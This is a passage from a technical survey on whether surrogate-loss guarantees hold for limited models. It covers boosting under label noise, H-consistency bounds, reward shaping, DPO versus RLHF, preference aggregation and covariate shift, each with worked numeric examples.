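Long and Servedio prove that for any noise rate below one half, and any loss in a family that includes the exponential and logistic losses, some value of γ has this effect. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes the same failure in a version with 21 yes-or-no features, where a simple majority vote is the best rule.

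None of this contradicts the consistency theorems. Each example still has a 90 per cent chance of being labelled plus, so a classifier that could set each score separately would give them all the same moderate positive score. As Long and Servedio explain, a linear booster instead has to choose between many errors that each add little to the loss and a few that each add a lot.

Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Some blamed convexity, because a convex loss keeps rising the more badly a classifier gets an example wrong, even though that example may be mislabelled. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in support of BrownBoost, an algorithm by Yoav Freund that uses a non-convex loss. However, training with a non-convex loss may get stuck in a poor local minimum.

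Brendan van Rooyen and others kept the loss convex but let it become negative, proposing the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m for a margin m. If the length of the weight vector is limited, random label noise does not change which linear classifier minimises this loss. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, show that this classifier can be bad even without noise. In their example, a quarter of the data lie at (1, 0), a quarter near (0, 1) and half at (γ, −2γ), all labelled positive. A given increase in margin lowers the unhinged loss by the same amount whether or not the example is already classified correctly. The minimiser therefore points towards the average of the examples and, for small γ, gets the last half wrong, so its robustness to noise is of little value here. Long and Servedio also note that the loss has done reasonably well on natural data.

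Mansour, Nock and Williamson, in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), published in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear class instead. They first extend the negative result to losses that treat the two labels differently, and find that the resulting classifiers can do even worse than guessing. They then present a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model. With the same convex losses on Long and Servedio's data, it fails when it builds linear classifiers but learns the best possible predictor at any noise level when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

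This shows that convexity alone does not cause the failure, but it is weaker evidence that richer models are the right remedy in practice. The data set has only three distinct inputs, and the learner sees all of them, so a decision tree can give each one its own score. Mansour and colleagues say this is why they do not study how well the models generalise. On real data, a richer class may also fit the noise.

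### H-consistency bounds

A theorem for limited models should compare a classifier with the best one in its own class. As before, R(f) is the error rate of a classifier f and Rφ(f) is its surrogate risk. Let R(H) and Rφ(H) be the lowest values of each in a class H. The four-point example rules out a bound on R(f) − R(H) that shrinks to zero with Rφ(f) − Rφ(H). At w = −0.1, the surrogate difference is zero, but the error rate is 0.5 above the lowest in the class.

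The bounds that Zhong and others have developed therefore need an extra term, the *minimizability gap*. It is the lowest risk that a single member of the class can reach, minus the average risk if we could pick a different member for each input. Writing M(H) for the gap in the error rate and Mφ(H) for the gap in the surrogate, an H-consistency bound has the form

R(f) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − Rφ(H) + Mφ(H)),

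where Γ is a concave function that never decreases. It must hold for every f in H and every distribution of data.

For example, take the hinge loss and linear classifiers w · x + b, with limits on the length of w and on the intercept, which must lie between −B and B. Zhong's bound is then

R(f) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ [Rφ(f) − Rφ(H) + Mφ(H)] / min(B, 1).

A short argument proves it:

1. At an input where the probabilities of the two labels differ by t, the wrong prediction adds t to the error rate.
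2. A score s between −1 and 1, counted as positive when it favours the likelier label, has an expected hinge loss of 1 − ts. A wrong prediction therefore has an expected loss of at least 1. Some classifier in H can reach a score of min(B, 1) at any input, for a loss of 1 − t min(B, 1), so the wrong prediction adds at least t min(B, 1) to the hinge loss.
3. Averaging over inputs gives the bound, because the average excess over the best member at each input is R(f) − R(H) + M(H) for the error rate, and the matching sum for the hinge loss.

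If the class contains all functions, a single classifier can be optimal at every input, so both gaps are zero. The scores are also unbounded, so the divisor is 1. The bound then becomes R(f) − R* ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*, the classical result for the hinge loss.

In the four-point example, some value of w is right for each input taken alone, so the average over inputs is zero on both measures. The gaps are therefore 0.25 for the error rate and 0.825 for the hinge loss. The class can give either input any score, so the divisor is again 1. After complete training, the bound limits the error rate to at most 0.825 − 0.25 = 0.575 above the best in the class, and the actual excess is 0.5. For the exponential loss, the bound is 0.747, which is barely restrictive because no classifier could exceed the best one's error rate by more than 0.75.

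More training cannot remove the part of the bound that comes from the gaps, so even fully minimising the surrogate "cannot guarantee", as Mao and colleagues put it, that the error rate approaches the best in the class. With common smooth losses, Γ behaves like a square root, so a small surrogate gap can allow a much larger excess error. This is one reason to want smooth losses with a linear Γ, which *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs.

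H-consistency bounds improve on the classical theorem mainly when the class limits the size of scores. Suppose a spam filter sees only messages with none of the words it looks for. Every message then gets the same score, the intercept, which cannot exceed 0.5. If 70 per cent of the messages are spam, the lowest hinge loss in the class is 0.8, against 0.6 for unrestricted scores. The classical theorem therefore allows an excess error of 0.2 even after complete training. The H-consistency bound correctly gives zero, because there is no gap when there is only one kind of input.

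But if the class can produce any score at each individual input, as in the four-point example, the best risk at each input is the same as for unrestricted functions. The H-consistency bound is then the classical inequality with its terms rearranged, which helps locate the problem but doesn't reduce it.

Mao and colleagues show that the gaps also vanish when some member of the class fits the data perfectly, a condition they consider relevant to large neural networks. This condition is reasonable for a network that can fit all its training data, but less so when the labels are inherently uncertain. They also cite a 2013 result of Long and Servedio that, in a limited class, minimising a consistent loss can leave a constant error rate while minimising an inconsistent loss reduces the error to zero. Consistency over all functions is therefore not a reliable way to rank losses for a limited model.

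### Adversarial robustness

Standard convex losses fail more broadly when the target is robustness to small changes in the input. The robust error rate counts a mistake whenever moving the input by at most γ could make the prediction wrong. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1, this happens when the margin is γ or less. A score between −γ and γ therefore counts as a mistake whichever label is correct.

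*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for this target with linear models. When the two labels are almost equally likely, convex losses favour scores near zero, which an adversary can exploit. Suppose γ is 0.2 and an input has a 55 per cent chance of being plus. The exponential loss is lowest at a score of 0.10, where the robust error rate is 100 per cent. Any score above 0.2 would reduce it to 45 per cent.

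Zhong extends the negative result to neural networks with one hidden layer and to the usual method of training, which minimises the worst value of a convex loss over all allowed changes to the input. For these losses, any H-consistency bound must allow an excess robust error of at least one half, even when the surrogate is fully minimised and its gap is zero.

One of two solutions is to use a non-convex loss such as the ramp loss, which is flat for badly wrong scores, falls linearly as the margin grows and then stays at zero. In an illustration by Bao and colleagues, the best linear classifier under a ramp loss left 1.2 per cent of examples within an adversary's reach, compared with 10.4 per cent under a hinge loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors. Zhong proves a linear bound for the worst-case version of the ramp loss.

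The other solution is to assume that labels are never close to evenly split. If one label has a probability of at least 70 per cent at every input and B is at least 1, Zhong's bound for the worst-case hinge loss limits excess robust error to 1.75 times the sum of the excess surrogate risk and its gap. The assumption about labels is plausible for clear photographs of animals, but not for predicting whether a borrower will default.

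Even a calibrated loss may not be consistent. Bao and colleagues stated that calibration for the robust error rate implies consistency, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample. Calibration concerns one input at a time, and a limited model may be unable to give the best output for every input at once. Zhong notes that the minimizability gap for the robust error rate is generally positive even when the class contains all functions.

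### When only the predictions are restricted

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) shows that hinge losses are also the only surrogates that always lead to the best permitted classifier when restrictions apply to which inputs it may label plus but not to its scores. For instance, a bank might require that its classifier never refuse a loan to an applicant if it would give one to an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income.

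For example, suppose a spam filter must treat two kinds of message alike. The first makes up 70 per cent of mail and is spam 70 per cent of the time. The second makes up the other 30 per cent and is spam 10 per cent of the time. Calling everything spam gives an error rate of 48 per cent, and calling nothing spam gives 52 per cent. The table shows the lowest surrogate risk for each choice, with no other constraint on the scores.

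| Choice | Error rate | Hinge risk | Exponential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything spam | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Call nothing spam | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Minimising the exponential loss selects the wrong option. The hinge risk is 0.24 above the error rate in both rows because, with the best scores the chosen labels allow, it always equals the error rate plus a constant that does not depend on the choice of labels. It therefore ranks all permitted sets of predictions correctly.

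The advantage disappears if the model also restricts the scores. In the four-point example, the hinge loss would lead to the correct choice if the two inputs only had to get the same label, but it fails because the model forces the score at x = 10 to be ten times the score at x = 1. The paper extends its results to rules for assigning treatments to patients, where a mistake is worse for some patients than for others.

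### Limited policies

Potential-based shaping also adds a constant, here to the expected return from a given distribution of starting states, but the constant is the same for every policy, good or bad. The best policy in any restricted class therefore stays the best, whether the restriction comes from a small network, a lack of memory or poor sensors. The potential may depend on facts that the policy cannot observe, such as a robot's exact position in a simulator.

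A reward change that preserves only the optimal policy gives no such protection. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, goes left or right, and then stops. It cannot tell the rooms apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. The table compares the true reward with two altered versions. The first altered version keeps the best action in each room, and the second adds shaping with a potential of 3 in room 1 and −2 in room 2.

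| Reward | Room 1: left, right | Room 2: left, right | Return for always left | Return for always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Same best actions | 1, 0.9 | 0, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Shaped | −2, −3 | 2, 2.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

A robot that could recognise the rooms would go left in room 1 and right in room 2 under all three rewards. The robot in this example cannot, so its best policy is always to go left. Shaping lowers the returns from always going left and always going right by 0.5 each, so the robot still learns to go left. Under the reward that preserves only which action is best in each room, it learns to go right, and its true return falls from 0.5 to 0.3. As in the four-point example, this proxy has the correct optimum for each case but the wrong losses for mistakes. Those losses determine the best policy when the robot cannot avoid every mistake.

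The guarantee applies to expected return from the starting states. If a designer instead scored a policy by the average value of the states it visits, shaping would subtract the average potential of those states. That average depends on the policy, so shaping could change which policy scores best.

### Limited value networks

Shaping can also leave the average learning update unchanged, even when the policy class is limited. The simplest policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Shaping changes the return from a state s onwards by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes there. Since the action probabilities must still add up to one, adding the same amount to every action's return doesn't change the average update, though shaping can make individual updates more or less noisy.

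Most practical methods also train a network to estimate the value of each state. Shaping changes the true value of a state from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), and a limited network that can represent V may be unable to represent V − Φ.

Suppose an agent chooses between moving to state 1, 2 or 3, which are worth 1, 2 and 3, with no discounting. Its value estimates must lie on a straight line, which fits these values perfectly. A shaping potential of 3 in state 2 and zero elsewhere changes the state values to 1, −1 and 3, and the least-squares line then gives estimates of 0, 1 and 2. Adding the shaping reward of 3 for moving to state 2 makes the three moves look worth 0, 4 and 2. The agent moves to state 2, although state 3 is still the best choice under both the original and the shaped reward.

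The shaping theorem still holds in this example because it concerns the returns that policies actually earn, not an agent's estimates of them. Wiewiora's proof that shaping only changes the starting values does not apply here, since it assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

Shaping can also help. If the true values were 1, −1 and 3, the straight line would wrongly rank state 2 above state 1 without shaping. A potential equal to those values would make the shaped value zero in every state, which even the simplest network can represent, and the agent would rank all three moves correctly. The effect of shaping on a limited value network therefore depends on whether V − Φ is easier to fit than V, which a designer can rarely check in advance because V is unknown.

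## Whether the guarantees hold for models trained on human preferences

Training on human comparisons can fail to produce the intended behaviour even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The model may be too limited to represent the best policy, the comparisons may not fit any set of scores, or the scores that fit them may differ from what people value on average. A larger model helps only with the first problem.

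### DPO with a small policy class

When the policy class doesn't contain the optimum that DPO and two-stage RLHF share, the two methods lead to different policies. RLHF still optimises the trade-off between reward and KL divergence over the policies available. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee work out what DPO optimises.

Each policy π that the model can represent corresponds to a reward, β log(π/π₀), which predicts how often people will choose one response over another. DPO finds the policy whose reward gives predictions closest to people's true choice probabilities. It measures closeness by the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the model can represent the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the result depends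 on which pairs people compared and how often.

DPO can make the best response the least likely, as a small example similar to theirs shows. A model can give a good, a fair or a poor response, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and its reference policy gives each a third of the time. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to e⁻ᶿ, eᶿ and 1. With β = 1, the rewards it can express are −θ, θ and 0, plus a constant, so no value of θ gives 2, 1 and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the fair and the poor response, DPO sets θ to 1 to match the difference of 1 between them, which makes the good response less likely than either of the others.

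| Training | Good | Fair | Poor | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly fair against poor | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, mostly good against fair | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| DPO, mostly good against poor | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

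In one row DPO gets a higher reward than RLHF, but only by moving so far from the reference policy that the added penalty outweighs the added reward. All the DPO rows assume exact choice probabilities and exact optimisation, and the reference policy covers every response, so the differences come entirely from the mix of comparisons.

RLHF with an accurate reward can't give a lower expected reward than the reference policy, however small the policy class. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so the optimum's expected reward must be at least the reference policy's plus the optimum's own KL penalty. DPO has no such guarantee, as the row with an expected reward of 0.85 shows.

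RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on having a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the advantage when the policy class is rich enough but the reward model is not, because DPO still reaches the optimum while RLHF may optimise a faulty reward. If the policy class and the reward model are both too limited, either method can perform better.

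### A repair for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that imitates RLHF without a separate reward model. Close to the reference policy, the result of RLHF depends only on the parts of the reward that the model's parameters can act on. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between the good and the fair response, so only the difference between their rewards matters. Adding the same amount to both does not change the policy that RLHF produces.

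AuxDPO therefore gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number and restricts these numbers to reward changes that would not change RLHF's solution. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then split into two parts: 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the model can express with θ = −0.5, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the extra numbers absorb. This fits every pair exactly, so the mix of comparisons no longer affects the result. The match with RLHF is only approximate, because the argument assumes a large β. At β = 1, RLHF's optimum is θ ≈ −1 rather than −0.5.

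In tests on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO always beat DPO at scoring the preferred response above the rejected one. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters generated correct answers to 25.4 per cent of questions before training. Training on a general preference dataset raised this to 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. Training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO.

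These large gains support the theory only indirectly. The experiments don't measure how far the true reward lay outside the policy class, and the two extra numbers per comparison may also help in other ways.

### Near-synonyms and vacuous bounds

DPO and RLHF's reward models both minimise a surrogate, usually the logistic loss, for the ranking error. The ranking error is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the rejected response higher. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for a broad type of model, no useful H-consistency bound connects the surrogate to the ranking error.

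They call a class of models *equicontinuous* if, for any ε, there is a prompt with two different responses that no model in the class scores more than ε apart. Neural networks plausibly meet this condition, since they tend to give near-synonyms almost the same score. The theorem also assumes that the class can rank any single pair correctly and that it includes a model that scores everything zero. The proof needs only one pair:

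1. Choose two responses that no model in the class scores more than 0.01 apart, and suppose that people always prefer the second.
2. Some model ranks this pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error in the class is 0. The all-zero model has an error of 1, because the definition counts a tie as a choice of the first response.
3. The all-zero model's logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best model can reach at most a difference of 0.01, for a loss of 0.688. The all-zero model is therefore within 0.005 of the minimum.
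4. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero. Any valid bound must therefore allow an excess ranking error of 1 when the excess loss is 0.005. Closer synonyms make the same argument for any positive excess loss, however small.

The earlier bound for the hinge loss has the same weakness, because its divisor is essentially zero for the score difference between near-synonyms.

This result is a worst case over all possible distributions, so it does not show that DPO fails on any given dataset. Mohri and Zhong prove that the problem disappears for a finite set of comparisons with consistent labels if the model can rank them all correctly and scale up its scores without limit. The theorem also concerns loss relative to the best model in the class, not the loss itself. Every misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.1 means that the model misranks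 at most 14 per cent of pairs. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result by suggesting that the error can stay high while the loss itself falls to zero. The bound on misranked pairs is loose on real data, though, because people disagree and the loss stays well above zero.

The harm from a misranking depends on the responses. Choosing the worse of two near-synonyms usually does little harm, although the ranking error counts it as a full mistake. Choosing the worse of two programs that differ by one character can do a lot of harm if only one of them runs.

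### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose a margin as the remedy. If every model in the class scores any two responses at least γ apart, and some models reach exactly γ in each direction, then excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ (with β = 1 and the minimizability gaps included on both sides). But a continuous network cannot meet this condition if it ranks the same two responses in opposite orders for two prompts, because the score difference has to pass through zero as one prompt changes gradually into the other.

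They therefore build the margin into the loss by subtracting γ from the score difference before applying the logistic function. The new bound holds for every class, but it has an extra term that measures how far the model falls short of the margin. In the one-pair example with γ = 1, that term is at least 0.994, so the bound rules out almost nothing. It becomes informative only when the model can separate the responses.

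The practical method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses, so it requires only a small margin between responses that mean nearly the same thing. On the most ambiguous fifth of test pairs from a standard preference dataset, SA-DPO ranked 70 per cent correctly, compared with 65 per cent for SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and 59 per cent for DPO. On pairs that differed clearly, its advantage over DPO was only about two percentage points. PairRM, an automatic judge, chose SA-DPO's generated responses over standard DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time.

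In one of their experiments, on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, SA-DPO's training loss fell to 0.003 while DPO's stalled at 0.17. They attribute the difference to DPO enforcing a margin on synonyms. But standard DPO has no margin, and for the same scores and β its loss is never higher than SA-DPO's, so the difference must have another cause.

Mohri and Zhong also recommend steeper losses, such as the cube of the hinge loss, for models whose score differences cannot grow large enough to meet the margin. In a test with a margin of 1, the cubic loss reached a ranking accuracy of 99.7 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for the logistic loss. This advice conflicts with Ben-David and colleagues' finding that steeper losses do worse in the worst case for linear classifiers. However, Mohri and Zhong's comparison assumes that the model can rank every pair correctly, whereas Ben-David and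 colleagues allow for outliers that even the best classifier gets wrong. Preference data may well contain such outliers, since annotators often disagree.

### Comparisons that no scores fit

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70 per cent of the time. These preferences rank the three options consistently, but no Bradley-Terry scores fit the percentages. In that model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. A 70 per cent preference has log-odds of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Twice that is 1.695, which would mean people prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time, not 70.

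Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The *curl* of three responses is the sum of the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. In the example it is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847. The *triangle-curl* is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples of responses, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, each log-odds is the difference between two responses' scores, and these differences cancel around every triangle. Conversely, if every curl is zero, we can pick any response as a benchmark and score the others by their log-odds of beating it, and all other comparisons will agree with those scores.

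The main theorem shows that the lowest excess logistic risk DPO can reach with a class of score models is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the class can approximate the best-fitting scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which does not depend on model size. Wills and colleagues also prove that the excess risk is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if all true and predicted choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

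When responses are drawn at random from A, B and C, with repeats allowed, the triangle-curl in the example is about 0.16. The theorem therefore implies that the unavoidable excess risk for an unlimited model is at most 0.0066. The actual value is 0.0056.

To find out what this costs, Wills and colleagues define *contextual preference accuracy*, the share of human judgments in which the trained model has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, with half credit for ties. They apply the standard theory of the logistic loss to show that

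shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

In the example, this allows a shortfall of up to 0.11. The actual shortfall is zero, because the best-fitting scores, about 0.58, 0 and −0.58, predict preferences of 64, 64 and 76 per cent, which are wrong in size but right in direction. A poor fit can also reverse an order. In the earlier search-engine example, the preferences also had a consistent order but no set of scores fitted them, and minimising a convex loss ranked two of the pages wrongly.

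A model with high contextual preference accuracy may still usually give the worse response, or one that nobody has judged, as in the earlier examples. The size of the triangle-curl in real preference data is also an open question, which Wills and colleagues leave to future work.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise start from the comparison data without assuming that scores generated them. They find that how efficiently a model learns depends on the pairwise margin and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

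### Unknown link functions

A positive triangle-curl rules out the Bradley-Terry model, but people's choices could still depend on scores. In the example with three preferences of 70 per cent, people might choose the higher-scoring response 70 per cent of the time, however large the difference in scores. The *link function*, which converts that difference into a choice probability, would then be flat on each side of zero instead of logistic.

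Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to train a policy without knowing the link. As in DPO, the optimal policy's log(π/π₀) stands in for the reward, provided the policy class contains that policy. The choice probability for a pair therefore depends only on the difference in this quantity between the two responses, through some non-decreasing function. Kallus offers three methods. The first finds, for each candidate policy, the non-decreasing link that best explains the comparisons, and keeps the policy with the best fit. The second estimates the link by regression. The third treats the task as a ranking problem, which needs no link. The unknown scale of the reward doesn't matter, because Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy instead of fixing β.

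The drawback of this flexibility is that reward differences must be inferred from the data without a known link. With the flat link, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 100, 1 and 0, but the two sets lead to different policies. This ambiguity disappears if the link keeps rising and the responses are varied enough, because score differences have to add up across many triples.

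Kallus proves that the learned policy converges to the optimum under conditions of this kind. Experiments on synthetic data and a Qwen3 language model serve as a proof of concept. The method does not address a policy class that is too small. It also assumes that everyone's choices reflect one shared reward plus random variation unrelated to the responses. That assumption fails when groups of people want different things.

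### When people want different things

Suppose 70 per cent of users favour response A by 2 units of log-odds and the other 30 per cent favour B by 6. Members of the first group choose A 88 per cent of the time, and members of the second choose it 0.2 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins about 62 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this perfectly, with A scoring 0.48 higher than B. Yet B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4.

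More data or a larger model would not correct the error. The triangle-curl would not reveal it either, because it is always zero when there are only two responses. The error arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the minority favoured B by 60 units instead of 6, A would still win 62 per cent of comparisons.

Whether A is the wrong answer depends on the target. A designer who believes in majority rule would choose A. The calculation also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so it would give extra weight to people who are merely decisive.

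*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. It gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on comparisons pooled from all users teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but hurts poorer students a lot.

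"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when preferences depend on context hidden from the reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another one. Political theorists have long studied the equivalent voting rule, and the training shares its weaknesses. For instance, annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

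The Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. In the two-group example, the deviations for A and B are not independent, because each person's group determines both. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

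### How much utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

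Let S be the log-odds with which a person picks a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0. If people make that choice correctly 99 per cent of the time, S is about 4.6. When each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(S/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ),

which is 2.34 for this value of S. To see why, suppose that about 2.3 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference then exactly balances the large group's weak one, so every comparison is a coin toss. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost always miss it.

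| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with S |

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and others, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit, rather than fitting scores. A policy can meet this guarantee and still make mistakes. In the two-group example, Nash learning would also choose A, because A wins 62 per cent of the time.

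RLHF does worse under a KL limit because the scores depend on which options people compared. Suppose S is 5, and 97 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Average utility is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B, and A wins 71 per cent of direct comparisons with B. But A wins only 3.2 per cent of comparisons with C, while B wins 3.6 per cent because the people who value B almost always choose it over C. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward ranks B above A.

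This does no harm if the model can give C, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the reference policy almost never gives C, the KL limit can leave A and B as the only real options. RLHF then moves almost all probability to B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. With S = 10 and a suitably small minority, A's average utility can be more than 600 times B's. Gölz and colleagues prove that no function of S bounds the distortion if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

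These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when the compared responses are very different from the reference policy's output. When the responses come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can be at least about S when S is large, and they leave an upper bound as an open problem.

One practical response is to detect disagreement before optimising. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the models information about which criterion applied to each pair. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to make chatbots produce harmful answers.

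An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for one trained only on helpfulness and 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom of its range, the rate for the combined data fell to 13 per cent with the better of their two models. That model was 66 per cent accurate on helpfulness judgments, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. Scoring this cautiously suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it would still undervalue the Pell Grant advice if the students who need it were too few to lower the bottom of the range for an answer that omits it.

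## Whether the guarantees hold when the data or the environment changes

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the data and environment are the same in use as in training. In practice, the mix of inputs may change, actions may have different effects, and the system's behaviour changes as it learns.

### Changed inputs

Suppose a company installs a spam filter trained on another company's mail. Statisticians call the change *covariate shift* if the mix of messages is different but each kind of message is as likely to be spam as it was in the training mail. If spammers start to imitate a kind of message that used to be harmless, the right answer for that kind of message changes, and no choice of loss can correct for that.

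Covariate shift does not move the optimum of a calibrated loss if the classifier can be any function, because the best score for an input depends only on the label probabilities there, not on how common the input is. If training stops near the optimum, a weaker guarantee can still hold. Excess surrogate risk is never negative at any input, so if no input is more than W times as common in use as in training, the average excess grows by at most a factor of W. With the exponential loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.0002 limits the excess error to at most 0.02. If W is 100, the excess surrogate risk could rise to 0.02, which limits the excess error to at most 0.20. For inputs that never occurred in training, there is no limit of this kind.

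With a limited model, the mix of inputs can determine which classifier training selects. In the earlier four-point example, three points at x = 1 have the label plus, one outlier at x = 10 has the label minus, and the model has to predict the same label for both inputs. If the outlier has a weight of k relative to each other point, the slope of the total hinge loss at w = 0 is 10k − 3, so training predicts minus everywhere once k exceeds 0.3. But minus is the better prediction only if k exceeds 3. The hinge solution therefore has the wrong sign for any k between 0.3 and 3, when outliers make up between 9 and 50 per cent of the data.

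The usual remedy for covariate shift is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, but minimising it can still produce the wrong classifier, as the four-point example shows for different shares of outliers.

| Outliers in training | Outliers in use | Error without weighting | Error with weighting | Lowest possible error |
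|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |

In the bottom row, weighting triples the error. Weighting correctly reproduces the data the classifier will be used on, but minimising the hinge loss on those data selects the wrong classifier.

Weighting is unnecessary if the model can represent the true label probabilities. The same parameters are then right for every mix of inputs, and weighting makes the estimate of them noisier. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, which for classification usually means minimising the logistic loss. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods as the amount of data grows without limit. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for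 Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, given enough data and some technical conditions, no algorithm beats it by more than a constant factor under covariate shift.

A shift between training and use still increases the amount of data needed to learn. In one example, a linear regression has d features and n training points, and the average input in use lies a distance a from the average in training. The excess loss is then roughly proportional to (d + a²)/n. With 10 features and a distance of 10, reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as much data as without the shift.

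The result fails for a model that cannot represent the truth. Suppose that y = x², that training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that inputs in use are between 1 and 2. The straight line that best fits the training data is 2x − 2/3, and its mean squared error in use is 0.089. Importance weighting changes the best line to 3x − 13/6 and reduces the error to 0.0056. Ge and colleagues prove that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer in such cases, while the weighted version converges to the best available one if the frequency ratio W is bounded.

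They also argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close to the favourable case. If so, covariate shift mostly means that more data is needed. Otherwise, weighting restores the best surrogate risk in deployment, but this may not give the lowest error, as the table shows.

### Changed dynamics

Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order in one environment may rank them differently in another. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem as long as the discount factor stays the same, because its potentials cancel regardless of the transition probabilities.

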